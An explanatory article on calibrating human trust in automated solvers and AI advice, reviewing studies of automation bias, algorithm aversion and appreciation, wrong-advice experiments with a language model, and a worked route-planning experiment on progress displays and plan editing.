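# Calibrating trust in AI solvers: experiments on whether people can tell good output from poor

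## What it means for trust to match a solver's quality

Trust calibration is how closely people's trust in an automated system matches the system's quality. Research on it began in the 1980s with operators of industrial machinery and now covers route planners, medical classifiers and language models. Calibration is hard when users have to act on an answer they can't grade.

Suppose a dispatcher at a firm of electricians gets a plan each morning from routing software that assigns customers to vans and puts each van's visits in order. The plan looks sensible, since it includes every customer and keeps every appointment. It requires 31 hours of driving, and the dispatcher cannot see whether a 24-hour plan exists. If one does, the firm is paying for seven hours of needless driving a day, but if not, a suspicious dispatcher would waste the morning rearranging the plan.

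### Trust, reliance and ground truth

A solver here is any automated system that returns an answer to a problem, such as the routing software. An interaction mode is what a person sees of the solver and can do with its output before judging it. For example, a dispatcher might receive only the finished plan, or might be able to drag a customer from van to van and watch the driving time change. Ground truth is the real quality or correctness of an output, which an experimenter has to know from an independent source.

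Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A dispatcher who could work out the best plan unaided would not need to trust a solver. Reliance is behaviour, seen in whether the dispatcher accepts, changes or rejects the solver's plan.

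Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a model from social psychology. Beliefs about the solver shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere. For example, a dispatcher may doubt the plan but send it out anyway because the vans leave in five minutes. Workload and self-confidence also change what people do without changing how much they trust the solver.

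The trust people report can differ from how they act. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 people decided, with the help of AI predictions, whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Their answers to a trust questionnaire correlated only weakly with how they used the predictions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, in which information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. An experiment that records only ratings therefore can't establish what people would do, and recording only behaviour leaves their reasons unknown. Inconsistent terminology adds to the problem, because some researchers define calibration by trust and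 others by reliance.

### Calibration and its failures

Lee and See picture calibration as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, and points below it represent under-trust, which they call distrust. As an example of over-trust, they describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. As an example of distrust, they describe some paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

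The usual names for the resulting behaviour come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people who must work with the result. One cause of misuse is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or to stop looking for such evidence. For a single answer, over-reliance means accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one.

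What does a person go on when deciding how far to trust? Lee and See name three grounds:

- **Performance** is what the system does, including its record so far. For the dispatcher this means how short past plans were.
- **Process** is how the system works, and whether its algorithm suits the job.
- **Purpose** is why someone built it. Software for parcel delivery may serve badly for electricians' appointments.

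People also infer one ground for trust from another. They take a good record as a sign of a sound algorithm, and they expect good results from an algorithm that seems sound. The second inference is risky for the dispatcher. Past plans are as hard to grade as today's, so the dispatcher has little evidence of performance and may base trust on how the process looks. The kind of evidence also depends on the interaction mode. A display of the solver's progress gives people evidence about its process, while they can learn about its performance by editing the plan to look for a shorter one.

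### The right level and the right order

Asking whether trust is calibrated can mean asking whether people, on average, trust about as much as they should (level), or whether they can tell good solvers or outputs from poor ones (discrimination). Suppose one solver returns a good plan 90 times in 100 and another 50 times in 100. Two dispatchers, Ana and Ben, estimate how many good plans in 100 each solver will return.

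| | Good plans per 100 | Ana expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better solver | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Poorer solver | 50 | 70 | 20 |

Suppose two solvers have qualities of 90 and 50. Ana expects 70 from each, so she is right on average but has no preference between them. Ben expects 60 and 20, which is 30 points too low for both, but he would still pick the better solver every time. Full calibration means expecting 90 and 50, which takes both Ana's accuracy about the average level and Ben's ability to discriminate between the solvers.

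Their faults also need different remedies. Ben's estimates are all 30 points too low, so someone can tell him to add 30 points to each. Changing every estimate by the same amount wouldn't help Ana, because she has no information that distinguishes the solvers. Lee and See call her problem poor resolution, which means that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

Real people can resemble Ana. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates a language model's answers to hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong. The group that saw only the answers, about 25 people, judged 57.3% of them correct when 50% were, so on average they looked fairly well calibrated, if a little generous. But they accepted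 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, and with roughly a hundred judgements of each kind, that six-point gap could easily be chance.

The opposite mistake is common in published work. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 studies and found that researchers most often tested calibration by asking whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. Wischnewski et al. call this "a relative measure". Ben would pass this test, and so would a person who trusted both systems far too much, as long as they trusted the better one more. Some studies go further and measure trust sensitivity, which is how much a person's trust changes when the system's reliability changes, but a large change can be an overreaction.

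Trust is hard to compare with quality partly because the two are often measured in different units. Ana and Ben gave their trust as an expected number of good plans, which an experimenter can compare directly with the true number. Most questionnaires instead produce a rating such as 5 out of 7, and no rule equates a 5 with a route that is 30% too long. With such ratings, an experimenter can test whether trust rises and falls with quality, but has little basis for judging whether the level of trust is right.

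### Trusting a solver and accepting an answer

A firm choosing routing software judges the solver as a whole, while a dispatcher looking at Tuesday's plan judges one output. Wischnewski and her co-authors connect these two judgements to how people use automation. Someone using a decision aid can follow or reject each suggestion, but someone who delegates a task, as in a self-driving car, has to accept or reject the whole system. Lee and See describe the same range as specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system in general.

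Knowing a solver's overall accuracy is not enough to decide which of its answers to accept. Suppose a solver is right 80% of the time, and a user knows this but cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If the user accepts everything, 80% of the decisions are correct. If the user instead accepts a random 80% of the answers to match the solver's accuracy, only 68% of the decisions are correct (64% are right answers accepted and 4% are wrong answers rejected). An acceptance rate equal to the solver's accuracy is therefore not a sign of good judgement. To exceed 80%, the user would need some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The calculation also changes if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

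Trust in a system as a whole and trust in its individual predictions also respond differently to experience. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK rated an AI system's predictions for 15 images of skin lesions. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in their mix of right and wrong predictions. The choice of set explained 0.2% of the variation in trust in the system as a whole, measured by a questionnaire at the end, and 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust ratings. Participants did not see the true diagnoses, so they had little reason to revise their general opinion of the system. The sets may also have differed in how convincing the predictions looked, so the 6.4% is weak evidence that people could tell right predictions from wrong ones. It is better evidence that a questionnaire at the end can miss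 differences that case-by-case ratings pick up.

When a study uses only one solver and its quality stays fixed, there is no better or poorer solver to compare it with. Spillner and her co-authors point out that researchers then usually look at behaviour on individual outputs, counting the wrong ones that people accept and the right ones that they reject.

### Why quality can be hard to see

Given a clear goal, such as the least driving time, a dispatcher can easily tell which of two route plans is better. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, contrast this with judging whether a plan is the best possible, which the same person may find very hard. A single van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. One shorter route proves that a plan is not the best, but proving that it is the best means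 ruling out all the others. Swapping two stops and getting a longer route is only weak evidence, since a much better plan may arrange the whole day differently. A computer can show only a small fraction of the possibilities.

So a dispatcher who sees a single plan has nothing to compare it with, which makes the plan harder to judge. An interaction mode can help in large part by letting users compare the plan with the solver's earlier attempts, their own answer, or an edited version of the plan.

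Other solvers, such as those that answer exam questions, give answers that are either right or wrong, but users may lack the knowledge to check them. Palod and his co-authors therefore chose participants with enough schooling to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem.

An experiment needs output whose quality the experimenter can see and the participant cannot. That requirement limits its reach. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration presupposes some authority on which outputs are correct, and that many decisions have none. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail who consults an AI tool. The question of which path is shorter has an answer, but nobody can know beforehand which path will spare the hiker an injury in the coming storm, and the hiker's goals may shift along the way. They argue that researchers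 often simplify such problems until they have a correct answer, then treat the result as if it covered the original problem. The objection doesn't apply to route plans, proofs and most factual claims, but it counts against generalizing results from those tasks to advice on, say, a change of career.

### The experiment in its simplest form

The basic design needs two solvers of known and different quality and two interaction modes. Liu and colleagues used it in their first study, where the good solver returned near-optimal routes for electricians and the poor solver returned routes 30% worse. Participants rated their trust in each solver, both with and without a display of its interim solutions.

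The experimenter has to vary both factors. If she tests only a good solver, any mode that raises trust looks like an improvement, and if she tests only a poor one, any mode that lowers trust does. Wischnewski and her co-authors excluded from their survey any study that compared trust with and without an explanation but ignored the system's real ability, because nobody could tell whether a rise in trust was deserved.

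We can judge how well trust matches quality by the gap in trust between the good solver and the poor one, and by whether that gap changes from mode to mode. The ratings below are invented, use a scale from 1 to 7, and include a third mode for contrast.

| Mode | Trust in good solver | Trust in poor solver | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Mode X | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Mode Y | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

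Mode X adds a full point of trust to both solvers, so it persuades people to trust the poor solver more without helping them tell the two apart. Mode Y lowers average trust, which a company that wants wider use of its software might count as a failure, but it is the only mode that helps people tell the solvers apart. The same layout works for single outputs if right and wrong answers from one solver replace the two solvers, and acceptance replaces the rating. In either version, the size of the gap doesn't show whether the overall level of trust is right. A rating of 3.4 for the poor solver may still be more trust than it deserves.

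## How people come to trust a solver too much or too little

People tend to rely too much on a solver when it is usually right and its occasional errors are easy to miss, and too little when they have watched it fail. Researchers can easily overlook one of these problems in a study designed to detect the other.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. For example, the dispatcher sends out a plan with a late appointment because the software, which normally warns of these, did not. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. The dispatcher makes this error by following the software's recommendation to move a customer to a van that the map shows is farther away.

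Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a flight-simulator experiment published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported it as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. Skitka describes the method in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching a map and some gauges for 100 events that called for a button press, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

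The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the events were not hard to notice. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and one followed none.

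Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, which announced 94% of events when they put the figure at about 81%. From these estimates alone, a researcher would have concluded that students trusted the aid too little, even though they followed most of its wrong instructions.

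Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). That fits the idea that they had handed over the job of watching. But Skitka notes that people could make commission errors either because they don't look at the other evidence or because they look and give it too little weight. Button presses alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters when choosing an interaction mode, because showing more evidence on the screen doesn't help someone who doesn't look at it.

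### Complacency under a heavy workload

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain complacency by how people divide their attention. They use the term for monitoring an automated system so loosely that its failures go unnoticed. In the research they review, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A system that has worked well for an hour seems the safest thing to neglect, and neglecting it does no harm until it fails. They find complacency among experts as well as beginners, and find that simple practice does not remove it.

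A laboratory study can make people look more careful than they are at work, because a participant judging route plans in a quiet room can give them full attention, while a dispatcher is also answering the phone. Skitka's students had to manage the joystick throughout each flight, which made the test more realistic in this respect. The aid did not seem to reduce their workload, since they kept the target centred no better with it than without it and rated the work just as difficult. To detect complacency, an experiment needs a competing task and enough good outputs before the first bad one for participants' attention to drift.

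### Losing trust after seeing errors

The best-known form of under-trust is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than the human alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes this reluctance. In their first study, 361 people used details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done on their course, and a statistical model made the same forecasts. Participants first either saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten new cases.

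Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, their confidence in it averaged about 2.5 or 2.6, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among those who had not seen its forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and these people were also less willing, as a group, to bet on it. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement does not fully explain it.

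One of the later studies complicates the idea that these people trusted the model too little. In it, 1,036 people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which the model made about half as much error as they did. Participants with no experience of the task expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right. Those who had watched the model perform expected about 15, and the true figure was 6. Watching the model had brought their estimates closer to the truth. They still expected it to get more ranks right than they would themselves, yet they were less likely to bet on it. Even among people who rated the model as more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

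A fall in trust after an error can be a reasonable correction. The harmful mistake in these studies was choosing a worse alternative, and an experiment can detect that only if it also measures how well people do without the solver. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) investigated one proposed remedy, letting people adjust a model's forecasts.

Errors may damage trust more when the solver presents them with confidence. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 questions one at a time, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had invented premises because people had looked up the answers in trials with real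 trivia.

For the control group, the AI's confidence was a useful guide throughout. The AI was right about 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% when right and between 20% and 55% when wrong. Another group saw the same kind of material, except that the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong and shown with confidence of 70% or more. After those questions, this group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group, and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 89%. They earned about 4.0 cents a question, compared with 5.2. Five right answers shown with low confidence lowered people's bets less.

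A follow-up varied the number of confidently wrong answers. One had no clear effect on people's bets, but three or more did. After five, people's accuracy in judging the AI had nearly recovered by the last 20 questions, to 90% compared with 92% in the control group, but they still bet less, at 5.3 cents compared with 6.8. People could bet either that an answer was right or that it was wrong, so a small bet shows doubt about their own reading of the AI's confidence, which is not quite the same as doubting its answers.

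Both experiments gave people feedback, which many users of solvers don't get. A dispatcher who can't grade past plans can go on trusting a poor route-planning solver for years.

### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Other experiments find that people favour algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half the participants read that this was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment, and the other half read that an algorithm had calculated it from such guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took an average.

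The measure was weight on advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means a person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The average weight was 0.45 when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would move to about 150 in the first case and 147 in the second. Logg and her co-authors described a similar experiment to other researchers, who predicted the opposite result.

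Both findings may be right. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and his co-authors also found that people with no experience of the model chose it more often than they chose the human. This suggests that people start out well disposed towards algorithms and turn against them after seeing errors. The results may also depend on whether the alternative to the algorithm is another person's judgement or the participant's own. People tend to give too little weight to advice from anyone, so an experiment that offers participants their own judgement as the alternative may be measuring overconfidence. When Logg and her co-authors offered that choice, the preference for the algorithm weakened. It also weakened among people who made forecasts for a living, and their accuracy suffered.

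Neither explanation accounts for all the findings. Aversion persisted when the alternative was a stranger's forecast, and Logg and her co-authors cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it err. The two effects also reveal little about calibration by themselves, because people can prefer algorithms to other people and still rely too little on a good one. The weight-guessing advice was almost perfect, so even the people who "appreciated" the algorithm would have done better to follow it more closely.

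### Five experiments with wrong advice

Most studies of reliance make people choose between accepting an answer and giving another. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, also allowed that answer in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives. They chose details that text on the internet seldom mentions, and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong.

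In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model each question. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so later experiments showed recorded wrong answers instead. Studies 2, 3 and 4 also varied payment. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

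| Study | Payment for accuracy | "Don't know" without AI | "Don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
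| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to the AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment, whether people asked for the advice or not. It also reduced the number of correct answers, so some people missed questions they would otherwise have got right. Yet people with the AI were more confident. In Study 2, without payment, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 among people without it.

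Payment helped a little. The researchers had predicted that it would make people readier to say "I don't know" and that the AI would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of the weakening. In Studies 3 and 4, payment raised accuracy only among people who had the AI. But a large gap remained, and it was expensive. The payment rule made answering worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure of being right. In Study 3, paid participants would have lost an average of about half a cent a question without the AI and about 6 cents with it.

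In Study 2, fewer people without the AI said "I don't know" than in the other experiments. The researchers suspected that asking for a confidence rating after every question had encouraged guessing. When they dropped the rating in Study 3, the share saying "I don't know" rose from 17% to 32%, although they changed other things too.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, following it cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The tool was unreliable, but the decision to follow it may still have been sensible. Stronger models that they tried often got these questions right, apart from the one about the vehicle, so someone used to such models had some reason to expect good advice. The experiments show how people act when that expectation is wrong, but not how they would have acted with an AI that was usually right.

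An experiment that gives only wrong advice can show over-reliance, but not how well people tell good advice from bad. Two users might each accept 85% of wrong answers, while one would also accept 85% of right answers and the other would accept all of them. The second user has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but both would get the same score in this experiment.

The same gap makes the effect of payment hard to interpret. In Study 3, people with the AI consulted it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions without payment and 4.53 with it. They chose whether to consult it before seeing its answer, so the drop can't reflect an ability to spot bad answers. With a good AI, the same caution would have led to fewer correct answers. Study 4 comes closer to showing that people can tell good advice from bad, because everyone saw the advice and payment still doubled the share of correct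 answers, from 7% to 14%. But general suspicion of the AI would also produce that result.

### Bias or a reasonable saving of effort?

On one account, over-reliance can be a reasonable choice rather than a bias, because checking an answer takes effort and often finds nothing. Suppose one route plan in ten has a fault that would waste seven hours of driving, and a careful check would find half of these faults. The check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 7 hours, or 21 minutes, per plan. If it takes the dispatcher an hour, and the dispatcher's time is worth as much as a driver's, then sending the plan out unchecked is the better policy, even though it will sometimes look like a mistake afterwards.

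Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the AI's explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted wrong answers. This pattern is consistent with people weighing the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, rather than deferring to machines out of fixed habit. It also suggests that explanations help when they make checking easier.

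The payment effects that Marcoccia and her co-authors found also support this, since people relied on the AI less when errors cost them money. But the stake was only 10 cents, and the researchers did not record whether anyone checked the advice elsewhere, so the remaining over-reliance could be bias or a reasonable choice to save effort. Saving effort is a weaker explanation for the flight simulator results, because the correct reading was on the same screen as the wrong instruction and people could check it at a glance. However, each glance took some attention from the joystick task, and the students, who took part for course credit, had little to lose by making a mistake. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to vary both the effort of checking and the penalty for errors. Over-reliance that persists when checking takes almost no effort and the penalty is large is good evidence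 of bias.

The accounts also suggest different remedies. If people are saving effort, designers can make checking easier or require some thought before acceptance. If they are biased, a warning might help. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, takes up the second idea. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them stay aware that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias". This duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it.

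In a second flight-simulator experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Those whose training covered omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. Neither kind of error changed reliably when students were told that they must verify every instruction, when the word "Verify" appeared beside each instruction, or when there was a second person in the crew.

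## A full experiment worked through: route-planning solvers of three qualities

A dispatcher can't look up how short the best route plan would be, whereas the students in Skitka's flight simulator had gauges to check. Liu and colleagues (*ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*, 2022) ran two studies of what else might help people judge a solver. In the first, people could watch the solver's progress towards its final plan, which made them trust a poor solver more. In the second, they could change the plan and see whether it got shorter, which helped them tell a good solver from a mediocre one.

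### The task and the solvers

In the task, a company sends electricians from a central depot to its customers. Each job takes a fixed time and must happen within a set time window, and every electrician returns to the depot at the end. The best plan keeps every appointment and covers the least total distance. Researchers call this the vehicle routing problem with time windows. Liu and colleagues chose it because it is easy to explain to people with no training but hard to solve.

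The researchers made each problem by keeping the depot in one place and placing customers around it at random. To control the difficulty, they then adjusted the time windows by hand so that those of neighbouring customers overlapped. In Study 1, the easy problems had 8 customers and 3 electricians, and the hard ones had 15 customers and 4 electricians.

Liu and colleagues generated all the plans before the experiment. They ran Gecode, a free optimisation program, on each problem for up to 30 minutes and kept the shortest plan it found, along with the longer plans it found on the way. They then ran it again with limits on quality to get plans 15% and 30% longer than the best one. They showed participants these plans as the output of different solvers. If the best plan for a problem covered 100 km, the good solver returned that plan, the medium solver returned one of about 115 km, and the poor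 solver returned one of about 130 km. The solvers appeared to take the same time, so participants could not use speed to tell which was better.

"Good" here means the best plan that the program found, which may not be the best possible. The program repeatedly changes part of a plan and looks for an improvement nearby, so it can miss a better plan that is arranged quite differently. This explanation comes from *Effective User Interfaces for Human-in-the-loop Optimisation* (Liu, 2019), a doctoral thesis that also reports both studies. One participant in Study 2 found a plan 3.8% shorter than the good solver's.

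### The screen, the training and the questions

The screen showed a map with each electrician's route in its own colour. Below the map was a timeline with a row for each electrician, with grey bars for the work at each customer and white bars for the customers' time windows. The screen also gave the total distance, but a participant who read "130 km" could not tell that a 100 km plan existed.

Training began with a short video. Participants then built their own plan for five customers and two electricians by dragging customers into place, and answered five questions about a sample plan. Next they inspected one good plan and one poor plan for the same problem. Finally, they read the rating questions and could ask about anything unclear.

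Users of real solvers seldom have the help of seeing a good plan beside a poor one. Liu and colleagues suggest that good plans tend to look "cleaner", with fewer overlapping routes and customers in tighter clusters. Participants may have learned this in training, which would have made them better than most new users at judging plans by eye.

Participants rated the quality of each plan from 1 to 7. After seeing all of a solver's plans, they answered seven questions about the solver on the same scale.

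| Measure | What the question asked about |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the solver performs its function properly |
| Understanding | How well the participant understands its strategy |
| Dependability | How far the participant can count on it to do its job |
| Consistency | How consistently it performs |
| Satisfaction | How satisfied the participant is with its performance |
| Faith | Whether it will be able to cope with future problems |
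| Trust | How much the participant trusts it overall |

The experiment therefore recorded opinions of single outputs and of the solver as a whole, and the two turned out to differ.

### Study 1: watching the solver's progress

Twenty-eight people took part in Study 1, mostly students and researchers in their twenties. Half counted as experts, meaning they were at least somewhat familiar with optimisation or had come across vehicle routing problems before. Everyone judged four solvers: a good and a poor one that showed their progress, and a good and a poor one that did not. The order of the solvers varied from person to person. For each solver, participants saw two easy problems and then two hard ones.

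The progress display consisted of a map animation showing each plan that the solver had found on the way to its final one, and a line chart of these plans' distances. Lee and See had advised designers to show a system's intermediate results in a form that its operators can understand. Liu and colleagues expected the display to increase trust.

The display raised trust only in the poor solver. A test for an interaction between solver quality and feedback found that the display's effect on trust depended on the solver (p = 0.009). Trust in the poor solver rose by 3.7 standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce, while trust in the good solver barely changed (0.1 standard errors). Ratings of plan quality, functionality, dependability and faith followed the same pattern. Without the display, people clearly trusted the good solver more, but the display almost closed that gap.

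The number of people who put the solvers in the wrong order also rose.

| | Neither solver shows progress | Both solvers show progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the poor solver's plans at least as good as the good solver's | 2 of 28 | 6 of 28 |
| Trusted the poor solver more than the good one | 5 of 28 | 13 of 28 |

If people had guessed which solver to trust, about 14 of the 28 would have chosen the poor one. Expertise helped little, since 6 of the 13 who did choose it were experts. A partly different group of 13 also trusted the poor solver with the display more than the good solver without it.

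The figure of 13 may be too high, however. The paper describes these people as trusting the poor solver "more", but the matching chart in Liu's thesis counts everyone who gave it an equal or better rating. Some ties could come from the upper limit of the 7-point scale, because Liu and colleagues suspect that the good solver's ratings were already so high that they had little room to rise. Suppose a participant would give the good solver 7 and the poor one 5 without the display, and would add two points to either for having it. The poor solver rises to 7 and the good one stays at 7, so they tie, and the display seems to have helped only the poor solver. This limit can produce ties but can't make anyone rate the poor solver higher than the good one, so the evidence that the display misled people is weaker if many of the 13 were ties.

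Either way, the progress display affected opinions of the solver more than opinions of its plans. At least seven people rated the good solver's plans higher overall but did not trust the good solver more. They had noticed the difference in quality, but the display seems to have influenced their judgment of the solver more.

Participants also said they understood both solvers' strategies better when they could see progress, even though they were then worse at telling the solvers apart. They rated the good solver as more consistent, although both were equally consistent. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised some of the poor solver's plans as bad but missed others, and so thought it was erratic.

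### What the progress chart could show about quality

In interviews after the experiment, three-quarters of participants called the chart useful, and one explained, "I can see that it is decreasing always." Eye tracking of 24 participants showed that 18 of them looked at the chart for an average of more than four of the nearly 100 seconds spent on each problem, which is long enough to see a downward trend.

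But the line fell in much the same way on every solver's chart. In pilot tests, people had quickly judged a solver by the slope of its line, so Liu and colleagues adjusted the bottom of each chart's vertical axis to make the slopes look alike and the fall take up about a third of the chart's height. The invented figures below show how this works for two solvers that start from the same plan.

| | First plan | Final plan | Range of the axis | Fall as a share of the chart's height |
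|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good solver | 150 km | 100 km | 0 to 150 km | One third |
| Poor solver | 150 km | 130 km | 90 to 150 km | One third |

The good solver has cut 50 km and the poor one only 20 km, but the two lines fall equally far on the screen.

The researchers had good reason to make the slopes alike, because a line's steepness depends on the first plan as well as the last. A solver that starts from a terrible plan can show a steep fall and still finish with a poor one. If the slopes had varied, people might have been reacting to differences in the starting plans. By making them alike, the researchers could test the effect of seeing progress at all, but they also removed any information about quality that the slope might have provided.

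The animation of earlier plans was not much more informative. The solver produced a new plan only when it had beaten its previous best, so every earlier plan was longer than the final one. This is true of any solver that works this way, however bad its final plan is. Participants who compared the final plan with the earlier ones could therefore learn nothing about plans the solver had never found.

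Study 1 is best read as a test of a display that contained almost no information about quality. People took the display as a good sign and trusted the solver more without good reason. This is a useful warning because many real progress displays are no more informative. The study does not show that people would misread a display from which they could judge quality. Some optimisation methods calculate a lower bound, a distance that no plan can beat. If the bound was tight, a chart of the plan's distance and this bound would show a small gap for a good solver and a large one for a poor solver. Liu and colleagues did not test such a chart.

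One possible reason an uninformative display raises trust is that people value visible effort. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, had 266 people search for flights on a simulated travel website. Among those who had to wait, some saw only a progress bar, while others also saw which sites the service was searching and the fares it was finding. The search results were identical, but people who saw the work rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

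The benefit disappeared when the result was visibly bad. In a later experiment, Buell and Norton simulated a dating website that showed some people a match whose photograph other participants had rated unattractive. After a 15-second wait, those who had watched the site work rated it 2.47, while those who had seen only a progress bar rated it 3.23. The poor solver's plans in Study 1 were 30% too long but kept every appointment, so they had no obvious fault to trigger this reaction. If this explanation is right, a progress display is most misleading when bad output looks acceptable, which is also when users most need help.

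Displays with more content can have a different effect. In the exam-problem experiment, Palod and colleagues also showed one group the language model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before its answer. This group accepted 75% of right answers, compared with 60% among people who saw only the answers, and both groups accepted 54% of wrong answers. Another group saw arguments for and against each answer and accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. In Study 1, by contrast, the extra trust went to the poor solver. The exam-problem groups were small, so these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that the result of Study 1 may not apply to everything a solver might show beside its answer.

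### Study 2: changing the plan

Most people in Study 1 could tell the poor solver from the good one when neither showed its progress. Liu's thesis explains that the researchers added the medium solver to make the second study harder. Thirty new people took part, half of them experts. Each judged all three solvers, with six plans from each, in one of three modes:

- **No interaction.** Participants saw the finished plan, as in Study 1 without the display.
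- **Manual editing.** They could drag a customer to a different place in an electrician's route or to a different electrician. The new total distance appeared at once.
- **Editing with a re-optimise button.** They could also press a button beside each electrician, which put that electrician's visits in the shortest possible order.

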